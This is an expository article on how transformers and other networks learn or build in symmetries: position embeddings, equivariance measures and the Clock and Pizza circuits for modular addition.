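Moving a picture sideways rarely changes what it shows, and moving a sentence further down a document rarely changes its grammar. Shifting the input is easier to study than replacing each weekday with the next, because it affects every token and a researcher can apply it without knowing what the tokens mean. Convolutional networks have this shift symmetry by construction, whereas transformers start with a much larger symmetry that their designers deliberately break.

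### Attention without positions

The vectors of n tokens form the rows of a matrix X. An attention head's scores for all pairs of tokens are S = XBXᵀ, where B combines the learned query and key matrices. Applying softmax to each row of S gives the matrix A of attention weights. The head's output is AXV, where V is another learned matrix.

Reordering the tokens replaces X with PX, where P is a permutation matrix. The scores become PXBXᵀPᵀ = PSPᵀ, which are the same numbers with their rows and columns rearranged. Softmax treats all rows alike and all entries within a row alike, so the weights become PAPᵀ. Since PᵀP is the identity, the output becomes

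PAPᵀ · PXV = P · AXV.

Without position information, reordering the input to attention reorders its output in the same way. The MLP and normalisation process each token separately, so the whole network is equivariant to all n! orderings of n tokens. This suits the point clouds of Santos-Escriche and colleagues, who gave their transformers no position information because the points have no order. It is a defect for text, because "dog" would get the same vector in "the dog bit the man" as in "the man bit the dog".

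In language models such as GPT-2, tokens cannot attend to later ones, which already breaks the symmetry. After one layer, the last token has received the same information whatever the order of the tokens before it. But each of those earlier tokens has attended to a different set of tokens, so the order matters from the second layer onwards. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2022) cites work by Haviv and colleagues in which such models performed adequately without any other position information.

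Designers usually add the information explicitly. In the simplest method, the model learns a vector pᵢ for each position i, called a position embedding, and adds it to the vector wᵢ of the token there. The attention score between positions i and j then has four parts:

wᵢBwⱼᵀ + wᵢBpⱼᵀ + pᵢBwⱼᵀ + pᵢBpⱼᵀ.

Moving a passage k places later replaces pᵢ with pᵢ₊ₖ and pⱼ with pⱼ₊ₖ. The scores stay the same if the last part depends only on the distance i − j and the two mixed parts do not depend on position. Training adjusts each position's vector separately, so the design does not ensure either condition. The network has to learn shift symmetry from data, and it can do so only within its window, because it has no vectors for later positions.

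### A learned grid

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the vision transformer to image recognition. The model cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives a 14 by 14 grid of patches, each 16 by 16 pixels. The model receives the patches as a list and learns one position vector for each place in the list, with no indication of which places are neighbours in the picture.

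Vision transformers learn the grid layout of image patches during training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues plotted how similar each patch's position vector is to all the others. Each vector was most similar to those of nearby patches, and more similar to those in its own row and column than to the rest. The pattern around one patch looks much like the pattern around another, shifted to the new position. In *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, Wennberg and Henter (2021) cite these plots as an example of the shift symmetry they found in text models.

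Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, tested whether a trained vision transformer relies on these position vectors to keep track of space. Their equivariance score ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how well a linear map can recover a layer's spatial pattern after a slight rotation, shift and rescaling of the picture. The average score over layers was 0.56 for the intact model and fell to between 0.45 and 0.47 when they removed the vectors, shuffled them or replaced them with noise. The vectors therefore contribute to equivariance, although part of the drop may be because the model had never run without them.

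A regular grid of vectors does not make the whole network equivariant. Shifting a picture by 16 pixels moves each patch's content to the next place in the list, but shifting it by one pixel changes the content of every patch.

### Measuring equivariance with a derivative

A direct way to measure equivariance is to transform an image and compute the size of f(g·x) − g·f(x). *REViT-v2* (2026) does this for a transformer designed to be equivariant to rotations and reflections, using random weights so that the result reflects the design rather than the training. But the result depends on how far the image is moved, and shifts by whole pixels miss an important kind of error.

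Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure what happens when the image has only just begun to move. Let Tₜ shift an image by a distance t, and let T′ₜ be the matching transformation of the output. The Lie derivative of a function f at the image x is

Lf(x) = d/dt [T′ₜ⁻¹ f(Tₜx)], evaluated at t = 0.

The expression in brackets moves the image, applies f and undoes the movement in the output. If f is equivariant, this always gives f(x), so the derivative is zero. Conversely, if the derivative is zero for every image and every direction of movement, f is equivariant to all shifts made up of small steps. The local equivariance error is the average of |Lf(x)|² over many images, divided by the number of outputs. An image classifier's scores should not change when the image moves, so T′ₜ does nothing, and the error measures how fast the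 scores change as it moves.

A chain rule lets the researchers trace the error to individual layers. If a layer h feeds a layer f, then

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + J · (Lh)(x),

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f at h(x). The total is the error that f adds plus the error from h after f has amplified or weakened it.

Gruver and colleagues applied the measure to 410 trained image classifiers, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and Mixers, which use MLPs to move information between patches. More accurate models had lower translation error. Among models of equal accuracy, they found no significant difference in error between convolutional networks and the others, and many vision transformers had lower error than many convolutional networks. The same trend appeared for rotation and shearing, and with two older measures that shift the image by up to ten pixels.

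Larger models, more training data and better training methods each reduced equivariance error more than BlurPool, a change to convolutional networks designed to make them more equivariant. One of the better training methods relied on blending images and pasting parts of one into another, which has no obvious connection to shifts. The comparison across models shows that a transformer can match the equivariance of a convolutional network without the convolutional design. It does not establish that equivariance makes models accurate, because the relationship it found is a correlation.

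### Why convolutional networks have no advantage

Convolution guarantees equivariance only for shifts by whole pixels, and other parts of the network break even that. Gruver and colleagues trace most of the equivariance error to aliasing, which occurs when an image contains detail too fine for its pixel grid. Stripes narrower than a pixel, for example, show up as wider stripes. When the picture moves, these false stripes move by the wrong distance, and sometimes in the wrong direction.

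In convolutional networks, much of the equivariance error comes from layers that reduce resolution and from activation functions, which add fine detail to smooth signals. In vision transformers, the first step, which converts the image into patches, contributes the most error, and the rest is spread evenly over normalisation, MLPs and attention. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for rotation and rescaling as for shifts. This supports aliasing as the explanation, since a failure specific to shifts would not produce the same pattern for rotation and rescaling.

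The learned symmetry is weaker on unfamiliar images. All the network types were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less equivariant on medical images unlike anything in their training data. The gap was about the same size for transformers and convolutional networks.

Gruver and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on ordinary images and trained it further on handwritten digits rotated by random angles. It misclassified 1.14 per cent of the test digits, while six networks with built-in rotational symmetry misclassified between 0.68 and 2.28 per cent. Accuracy is an indirect measure of invariance here, since a model that handled some angles badly would have made more mistakes.

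Newer results for large models are less favourable when the models aren't trained for the symmetry. *EquiVLA* reports the equivariance error of GR00T N1.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, under eight rotations of the scene. The error averaged 7.75, compared with 0.28 for a version with built-in symmetry. A robot controller has to rotate its output along with the scene, which is a stricter requirement than giving the same answer whichever way a digit faces.

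### Inside vision transformers

Stable class scores are weak evidence of how a network achieves them. The network could contain feature families joined by symmetric weights, discard an object's position early on, or use a late layer to average out the errors of earlier ones. Bökman and Kahl's counterexamples showed that a network can even be exactly invariant without having equivariant layers.

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, looked inside for the kind of copies that Olah and colleagues had found by hand. For each feature c in a layer, they computed its map of activations on a rotated image. They then rotated the maps that all the features c′ had produced for the original image and took the best match:

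score(c, g) = maximum over c′ of the correlation between f(g·x)_c and g·f(x)_c′.

A high score means that some feature in the layer responds to the original picture as c responds to the rotated one. If c matches only itself, it is invariant.

In a small convolutional network trained on digits, this equivariance score was much higher than the corresponding invariance score in the early and middle layers, so the network had learned rotated copies of features more than rotationally symmetric ones. Rotating the training digits made no visible difference to these layers, even when the network was trained to report the angle. These copies therefore seem to arise from the contents of ordinary images, without the task requiring them.

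For translation, training on randomly cropped images raised the scores in the middle and late layers, while training on mirrored images had no significant effect. The equivariance scores were no higher than the invariance scores, so cropping did not produce additional copies. Networks with fewer features per layer scored higher, which the researchers interpret as a sign that equivariance helps a network use its limited features efficiently. This result is not a by-product of the measure, because a maximum taken over fewer candidates should, if anything, be lower.

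Bruintjes and colleagues also found that four convolutional networks were more equivariant to both translation and rotation in their intermediate layers than a vision transformer and a Mixer. This does not contradict Gruver and colleagues, who compared final outputs. But the measure may understate transformers' equivariance to rotation, because it compares one coordinate with another. If the copies lie along directions of the residual stream that are not coordinates, no single coordinate will match another well. This objection is weaker for translation, because every direction should simply move with the image.

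Lin and colleagues' score, which avoids matching coordinates, also shows a difference. In ResNet-101, another convolutional network, it fell from 0.94 in the early layers to 0.51 at the end. In the vision transformer, it began at 0.44, rose to about 0.59 and ended at 0.47, close to ResNet-101's final score. The transformer's invariance score stayed between 0.03 and 0.06 throughout, although Lin and colleagues left out the extra token that many vision transformers use to collect information about the whole image.

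*Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) shows that both this score and the Lie derivative can fail on hidden layers, because each assumes a particular way that features should transform. Lin and colleagues' score did not detect the symmetry of networks in which a rotation also mixes features at the same location. On a version of the Lie derivative measure, a network that was exactly equivariant by design scored worst, and an untrained network whose output hardly depended on the input scored best. These failures are less of a concern for the 2022 survey, because the outputs of accurate classifiers vary between images and should stay the same when an image moves.

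Their alternative uses centred kernel alignment, a standard way of comparing representations. It tabulates how similar a layer's activations are for every pair of images, does the same for the transformed images, and compares the two tables. If the transformation only rotates or reflects the activation space, all the similarities stay the same and the score is 1, so one doesn't need to know which rotation or reflection the network uses. A score below 1 rules out exact equivariance of this kind, but a high score does not show what rule connects the two sets of activations.

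Schlesinger and colleagues trained several kinds of network, including vision transformers, on tasks from image recognition to fluid flow. Adding rotated examples made the last layer more equivariant on most tasks. The exception was colouring black-and-white pictures, which probably depends more on texture than on position. Their results support the older finding that suitable training data increase learned equivariance, and extend it beyond classification.

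*Flow Equivariant World Models* (2026) reports a learned symmetry in the internal state of a model that predicts how a scene will change. The model's designers wanted the state to move with the objects, but left the vision transformer at the model's input to learn this. They trained a simple decoder to read a block's position from the state, then checked whether the decoded position moved as far as the block did. The average error fell from 6.96 units before training to 0.22 afterwards.

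Santos-Escriche and colleagues give the clearest account of a mechanism. Their small models learned to recognise an object wherever it lay in space. In the first layer, the points mostly attended to a single point of the object, a landmark that often stayed the same after a shift. The attention output pointed in the opposite direction to the residual stream, as it would if the layer were subtracting the landmark's coordinates from those of every other point. Such a subtraction would leave each point's position relative to the landmark, which a shift doesn't change. Attention layers without the residual stream could not learn to be both invariant and accurate. The researchers had not yet intervened on the landmark in a trained model to test whether the model's answers depend on it.

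All these measures are computed from activations or outputs. They show that vision transformers can learn approximately equivariant outputs, and they give partial evidence of equivariant hidden layers. They do not test whether the weights between two families of features depend only on the relationship between the features, as the weights in InceptionV1's curve circuits approximately do.

Designers can impose that condition on a transformer. Attention is already equivariant to reordering the patches, but this is not enough, because rotating an image by 90 degrees also turns the picture inside each patch. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each patch one set of features for every rotation or reflection g in the group. The weights from set g to set h depend only on the combination h⁻¹g, which for a group of rotations is the difference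 between the two angles. Patches that a rotation moves onto one another, such as the four corners, share a position vector. The researchers report that this design improves accuracy and lets the model learn from fewer images, which suggests that ordinary vision transformers do not learn all of the useful symmetry on their own.

### The helix in GPT-2

The language model GPT-2 has 1,024 position vectors, each consisting of 768 numbers in the smallest version. In *GPT-2's Positional Embedding Matrix Is a Helix*, Yedidia (2023) found that three dimensions account for 90 per cent of the variation among these vectors. In those dimensions, the vectors for successive positions form a helix. The pattern was clear in eight of nine GPT-2 models from OpenAI and Stanford and much weaker in the ninth, GPT-2 XL. The token vectors lie mostly outside these three dimensions, so adding them to the position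 vectors mixes the two kinds of information very little.

On an ideal helix, the same motion takes each position to the next, turning it by some angle ω and moving it slightly along the axis. This is a learned action of the group of shifts. It is less likely to arise by chance than a ring of weekdays, because four steps determine an affine map of three-dimensional space (a linear map followed by a translation), which leaves about a thousand other steps to test it. Yedidia presents plots but does not report such a test, and the first and last positions clearly depart from the curve.

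The helix would make it easy for a head to look back a fixed number of tokens. Suppose the query matrix turns the circular part of the position vector back by N steps and the key matrix leaves it unchanged. For a query at position m and a key at position n, the circular part of the attention score is proportional to cos(ω(m − N − n)). It is largest when n = m − N, wherever the passage lies in the window. With a circle alone, the score would repeat after every full turn, but on a helix these positions also differ along the axis, so the head can distinguish them. A straight line would also have equal steps, but the vectors at its far end would be very long, and normalisation would remove much of the difference between them. Gibson (2025) found that the lengths of GPT-2's position vectors vary only moderately after the first hundred positions, which fits this explanation.

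Other models show that shift symmetry does not require a helix. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, compared position vectors across several model families. In GPT-2, the similarity between two vectors rises and falls periodically with the distance between their positions. Among Meta's OPT models, the version with 350 million parameters shows similar waves, but smaller and larger ones do not. In the largest Galactica model they examined, similarity tends to decrease with distance. A steady decrease also respects shift symmetry if it depends only on distance. Luo and Love consider the purpose of the waves unexplained.

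### Symmetric weights, unstable outputs

Wennberg and Henter tested whether the inner product of two position vectors depends only on the distance between the positions. They computed it for every pair and arranged the results in a table. If so, each diagonal of the table contains a single repeated number. Such a table is called a Toeplitz matrix, and a circulant matrix is its counterpart for positions on a circle. The pattern was faint in older language models and clear in newer, better ones. In ALBERT, a compact model from Google, it became stronger with longer training.

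They then looked at how the position vectors affect attention by replacing every token with the average token and computing the scores that ALBERT's first layer would assign from position alone. The tables of scores for its 12 heads were also approximately Toeplitz. These tables combine the position vectors with the learned query and key matrices, so the symmetry extends to the weights applied to the vectors. This is the closest parallel so far to the circuits in InceptionV1, with positions in place of orientations, though it covers one layer and a simplified input.

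The outputs of similar models are much less symmetric. Sinha and colleagues numbered the tokens of a sentence from, say, 101 instead of 1, which changes every position but no distance between words. They kept a special start token at the first position because the models did even worse without it. The shift made GPT-2, OPT and BART much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but had little effect on RoBERTa. GPT-2 gave more than 70 per cent of the sentences their highest probability when they began at the usual position. On six other tasks, OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters gave erratic results, and the larger ones were no more stable.

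The test may understate what the models learned. In training texts, a sentence that starts at position 101 normally has a hundred tokens of text before it. In the test, those earlier positions were empty, so the input was unfamiliar as well as shifted. Unfamiliarity does not fully explain the result, however, because when Sinha and colleagues trained models further on shifted sentences and tested them at the same shift, they still performed worse than models trained and tested at the usual position.

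*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) reports that trained transformers, including GPT-2, often use the same procedure at different positions. It conjectures that this happens when the right answer does not depend on where the text begins, which is approximately true of language except at the start of a document. If so, GPT-2 learned an approximate symmetry that holds for the texts it was trained on but fails when a sentence appears at a late position with nothing before it.

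### Rotary embeddings

Most current models no longer have to learn the symmetry, because rotary position embedding, which Su and colleagues introduced in 2021, builds it into the attention scores. Luo and Love list LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek among the language models that use it. *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2026) calls it a core component of modern transformers for language, images and 3D data.

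The method adds nothing to the residual stream. It rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position just before the model compares them. In two dimensions we can write a query q and a key k as complex numbers, so that multiplying by e^(iα) rotates them by the angle α. *Conformer-based End-to-end Speech Recognition With Rotary Position Embedding* (2021) gives the score between a query at position m and a key at position n as

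Re[(q e^(imθ)) (k e^(inθ))*] = Re[q k* e^(i(m−n)θ)],

where the star reverses the sign of the imaginary part, Re takes the real part and θ is a fixed angle. The positions enter only through m − n. If θ is 10 degrees, the method turns a query at position 7 by 70 degrees and a key at position 4 by 40, a difference of 30 degrees. At positions 107 and 104 the angles are 1,070 and 1,040 degrees, and the difference is still 30. For longer vectors, the method divides the coordinates into pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed.

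These rotations form a representation of the group of shifts, since rotating by m steps and then by n steps is the same as rotating by m + n. They resemble the turning part of GPT-2's helix, but the designers chose the speeds and training does not change them. Numbering a text's tokens from a later starting point leaves every score the same, and so the model's output, apart from rounding. Putting other text before a passage can still change the output, because its tokens can attend to that text. A model can also work out absolute positions, since the first token is the only one with nothing before it.

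Shift symmetry in a model with rotary embeddings is weak evidence that transformers discover symmetries by themselves, because the embeddings supply the rotations, just as convolution builds shift symmetry into a convolutional network. Stronger evidence has to come from quantities whose rotations the model must learn, such as the numbers in a sum.

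## How do small networks learn addition modulo a number?

Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after division by p, so 10 + 3 is 1 modulo 12, as on a clock face. The numbers from 0 to p − 1 form the cyclic group Z_p under this operation. A network trained on such sums starts without this structure, because each number is a separate token with a random initial vector. Its vectors for 5 and 6 are initially no more alike than those for 5 and 60. If the trained network places the numbers on a circle, it has learned that arrangement from the sums.

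In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113. The input is two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign, and at the equals sign the network produces a score for each of the 113 possible answers. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these but failed on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call such delayed generalisation grokking.

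### Adding angles

Nanda and colleagues then worked out the algorithm behind the correct answers. The network uses a few frequencies k, which are whole numbers. At each one it places the number a at the angle wa on a circle, where w is k × 360/p degrees, so the vector for a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa). The attention and MLP layers combine the two angles through the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

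sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

The output weights then give each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

This last step is linear because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the weights can store. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, one step is about 51.4 degrees. The number 5 lies at 257.1 degrees, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 lies at 205.7 degrees, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97 for the sum, which is the point at 102.9 degrees. That is two steps from zero, so the answer is 2. The table shows the scores of all seven candidates, first at this frequency alone and then with the scores from other frequencies added.

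| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 1 and 2 | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| k = 1, 2 and 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, 1 and 3 score nearly as high as the right answer because they are next to it on the circle. At another frequency the right answer has different neighbours, and only the right answer scores highly at every frequency. Combining frequencies helps much more modulo 113, where a single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and the runner-up 0.998. If we add the scores from the five frequencies that the trained network used, with equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than 2.6.

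### Evidence from a trained transformer

The number vectors had appreciable size at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. This sparsity appears only in the Fourier basis that suits the operation. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 seems to use all frequencies until one relabels the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

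The weights from the MLP neurons to the answers had the same structure. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, reproduced the weight matrix with an error below 0.55 per cent of its size. The MLP activity feeding each pattern followed cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), which explained 93 to 98 per cent of its variance. With one fitted weight per frequency, the predicted formula explained 95 per cent of the variance in the scores across all pairs and answers.

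Most individual neurons also fitted this account. For 433 of the 512, a quadratic polynomial in the cosines and sines of a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance, and their output weights contained only that frequency. The network therefore runs five versions of the calculation in parallel, one for each frequency, and adds the results.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network depends on this structure by removing parts of its computation and measuring the loss, which is high when the network gives the right answers little probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. Keeping only the ten directions of MLP activity that feed the output patterns halved the loss. Removing those ten raised it from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73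 of a network that guesses evenly. This is strong causal evidence, although deleting a circle is a less precise test than rotating all five by matching angles and checking that the answer shifts.

The circuit formed well before the jump in accuracy. From about pass 1,400, removing the five frequencies increasingly harmed the network's answers on training pairs, so the network had already begun to replace memorised answers with the general method. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only after pass 9,400, when weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the remaining memorisation.

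### Shifting one number or both

Adding g to a adds g to the sum, so every score should move g places along the list of answers. If Q(a, b, c) is the score for answer c, the condition is

Q(a + g, b, c + g) = Q(a, b, c),

and likewise for b. This is equivariance, with the group acting on the input by addition and on the scores by a cyclic shift. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, call a function bi-equivariant if it has this symmetry in each input separately, and found that networks trained on group operations, including non-cyclic ones, learn it approximately without any help from their design.

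The two conditions together mean that Q depends only on a + b − c. Any such function is a sum of Fourier modes in a + b − c, and the formula Nanda and colleagues recovered is one of these modes. A network that has only memorised its training pairs violates the symmetry, since shifting a training pair usually produces a pair outside the training set.

But a network can also add correctly with less symmetric scores. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the algorithm above the Clock and described an alternative. They trained two transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention weights. Ordinary attention can multiply the vectors for a and b because its weights depend on the input, while constant attention can only add them.

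In the rival algorithm, the Pizza, the network averages the points for a and b, which gives a point inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, at the angle w(a + b)/2, so the network can find the sum from the slice in which the midpoint lies. It must treat the two ends of the line alike, and it can do so by doubling the angle. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons are enough to compute an absolute value. The midpoint's distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, and this factor remains in the scores:

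Clock: Q = cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: Q = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

Shifting a and c by g leaves the Clock score unchanged. In the Pizza formula, the second factor stays the same but the first becomes |cos(w(a − b + g)/2)|. For example, modulo 7 at k = 1, the Pizza score of the right answer to 5 + 4 is 0.90. Adding one to both inputs gives 6 + 5, and the score of the right answer, now 4, is still 0.90. Adding two to only the 5 gives 0 + 4, and the score of the right answer falls to 0.22. A shift therefore preserves the score from a single Pizza frequency for all inputs only when both inputs move by the same amount. Modulo 59, there are 3,481 ways to shift the two inputs. If c shifts to match, all of them preserve the Clock score, but only 59 preserve the score from a single Pizza frequency.

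If p is odd, the first factor is never exactly zero, so the right answer still scores highest in exact arithmetic. But its lead is very small when a and b lie nearly opposite each other, so small errors in the network can change the answer. Other frequencies can compensate, because numbers that are opposite at one frequency may be close at another. At k = 1, 2 and 3, the right answer to 5 + 4 scores 0.90, 0.62 and 0.22, while the right answer to 0 + 4 scores 0.22, 0.90 and 0.62, which gives the same total. For any prime p, adding all frequencies with equal weight gives the right answer the same score for every pair of unequal numbers, so several Pizzas together can be more symmetric than each one alone. A network that uses only a few frequencies gets only part of this benefit.

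### Telling the algorithms apart

Zhong and colleagues also used the symmetry that separates the formulas to classify trained networks. They calculated how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs with the same a − b, and divided this by its variation over all pairs. This ratio, which they call distance irrelevance, is zero if the score depends only on a − b, as in a Pizza. It was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

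A high ratio does not show that a network has the Clock's full symmetry. The 0.85 means only that a − b explains little of the variation in the correct answer's score. In an ideal Clock that score never varies, so the ratio would be zero divided by zero. When the researchers restricted the ordinary network to one circle at a time, the score varied with a + b, although it would be constant under the Clock formula. They suspect that the last step, reading the answer from the angle, is imprecise.

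The other measure compares the effect on a score of slightly changing the vector for a with the effect of slightly changing the vector for b. A Pizza uses only the sum of the two vectors, so the two effects are equal. They generally differ in a Clock, because it multiplies the vectors together. The average similarity between the two effects was 99 per cent with constant attention and 33 per cent with ordinary attention.

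Isolating circles gave more direct evidence. With only one circle left, the constant-attention network answered 32.8 per cent of all pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles it reached 91.4 per cent. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on a − b, and it reached 100 per cent with three circles. For each isolated circle of the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in all the scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The formulas overlap, so the comparison matters more than either figure. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that each family of functions explains 81 per cent of the variance in an artificial example of the other.

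Zhong and colleagues also trained transformers that mixed constant attention with ordinary attention. Networks with a low share of ordinary attention mostly learned Pizzas, and those with a high share mostly learned Clocks. The transition was fairly sharp and came at a higher share in wider networks. These results cover only the networks with clean circles, about a third of the one-layer transformers they trained.

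### Approximate cosets

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. If a sum modulo 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, a set of evenly spaced numbers such as 3, 10, 17, and only one number lies in both cosets.

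A neuron can exactly detect a coset if its frequency shares a factor with the modulus. At frequency 11 modulo 66, the cosine repeats every six numbers, so it depends only on the remainder after division by 6. Modulo 67, which is prime, the same frequency repeats only roughly every six numbers. A neuron that responds most to 0 responds a little less to 6 and 61, and less again to 12 and 55. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of numbers an approximate coset. In their account, each frequency raises the scores of one approximate coset of answers, and the total score is highest for the number in all of these approximate cosets.

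The theory also gives an estimate of how many frequencies a network needs. A rough calculation for random frequencies shows that a number proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is usually enough for the right answer to score clearly higher than the others. One choice of constants gives the natural logarithm, which is 4.7 for a modulus of 113, close to the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found. In networks trained with moduli from 3 to almost 5,000, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically. McCracken and colleagues also replaced neurons in networks of up to four layers with fitted sinusoids, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent in most training settings. They also explained why some networks show odd-looking curves instead of clean circles. The curves appear when one plots a component from one frequency against a component from another.

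The analogy with remainders is looser than the name "approximate coset" suggests. The definition sets no limit on the length of the run, and a neuron that computes the positive part of a cosine responds to about half of all numbers. Networks also don't reliably prefer exact cosets. They preferred them modulo 66, but 100,000 small networks trained modulo 91 used all frequencies about equally often, as networks did modulo 89, which is prime.

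The account shows that Clock and Pizza share a general strategy, but it doesn't resolve their difference in symmetry, because a network can intersect approximate cosets whether or not their strength depends on a − b. McCracken and colleagues tested equivariance by shifting both inputs by two and observing that each frequency's contribution to the scores moved by about four. A single Pizza frequency also passes this test. Distinguishing the two formulas would require shifting only one input.

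### One phase or two

The wiring of individual neurons explains the difference better. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a simpler network without attention, which adds the vectors for a and b and passes the result to 512 neurons. Modulo 23, every neuron settled on one frequency. We can describe it by its preferred position s on the circle. Its input is

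cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − s)),

and its output weight for answer c is proportional to cos(w(c − 2s)). A neuron that responds most when both numbers are at s therefore supports the answer 2s. Within each frequency the neurons had nearly equal strength and their positions were spread almost evenly around the circle.

These neurons are copies of one template, like the curve detectors, and their weights share a symmetry. Adding g to both a and b gives the neuron at s + g the input that the neuron at s had before, and the output weights of the neuron at s + g support an answer 2g further on. But adding g to a alone produces an input that no neuron in the family had before, because each neuron uses the same position for both numbers. The total input is 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w((a + b)/2 − s)), and the first factor is the same for the whole family. If the positions are evenly spread, the neurons'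 combined output is the Pizza formula.

A network can produce the Clock formula if each neuron measures a from a position s and b from an independent position t, and raises the score of the answer s + t. If the pairs (s, t) evenly cover all combinations, shifting either input maps the set of neurons onto itself. The scores then depend only on a + b − c, and the output weights limit them to frequency k. One layer of ReLU neurons can therefore produce the Clock's scores without any multiplication in the attention layer.

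Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, measured these positions in 703 trained networks of each of four designs. The positions coincided when the design added the two vectors and were largely independent when it kept them side by side. In transformers with either constant or ordinary attention, the positions nearly coincided. In the networks that Zhong and colleagues had presented as typical, two dimensions explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in the inputs to the neurons of one frequency, as expected if those inputs depend only on the sum of the two vectors. In the network with ordinary attention, too, the neurons responded most when a was close to b.

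Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure Clock doesn't occur naturally and that the two kinds of transformer use the same algorithm. The first conclusion is persuasive for the inputs to the neurons, but the second goes too far. On the similarity measure that Zhong and colleagues introduced, the transformers with constant and ordinary attention still differed strongly as groups, though some individual networks overlapped. A few neurons in the ordinary transformers also contained a term in a + b, which adding the vectors cannot produce and which may account for the more Clock-like scores. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports networks with scores close to the Clock's, with distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 and almost no trace of the Pizza's factor. The disagreement is therefore one of degree. The networks build their answers from the same kind of neuron, and their symmetry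 depends on how independently those neurons respond to the two inputs.

### Comparison with the vision circuits

The circuit for modular addition matches the pattern expected of a symmetric circuit in a transformer, with circles in the residual stream and copies of a feature where an activation function acts on individual neurons. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, the 44 neurons at frequency 14 all send their output to one plane. This resembles the way InceptionV1's early curve detectors feed later ones through weights that rotate with the curve's orientation.

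Modular addition is itself a group operation, and every training example follows it exactly, so any network that adds correctly must shift its answer by g when one input shifts by g. InceptionV1's labels did not require this kind of symmetry in its curve detectors. These experiments therefore show how a transformer can implement a symmetry that its task requires, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it would learn an approximate symmetry from ordinary data.

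Curves at similar angles share many pixels, so images already contain the order of the orientations. Number tokens have no such resemblance, which made the small networks' task harder in this respect. The circles they learn also need not follow counting order. At frequency 14 modulo 113, for example, the neighbours of 0 are 8 and 105. According to He and colleagues, the choice of frequency depends on chance. During training, the frequency whose random initial weights were largest and best aligned comes to dominate over competing frequencies within each neuron. Two networks can therefore learn the same method of addition but arrange the numbers in different orders.

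## What do networks learn when the group is not a cycle?

Addition modulo p gives the same result in either order, and every irrep of a cyclic group acts on a single number or rotates a plane. In many other groups, the order of composition matters and some irreps need more than two dimensions. The usual test case is S₅, the group of all 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects in numbered places. The product xy applies y first and then x. If x swaps places 1 and 2 and y swaps places 2 and 3, then xy moves the object in place 1 to place 2, while yx moves it to place 3.

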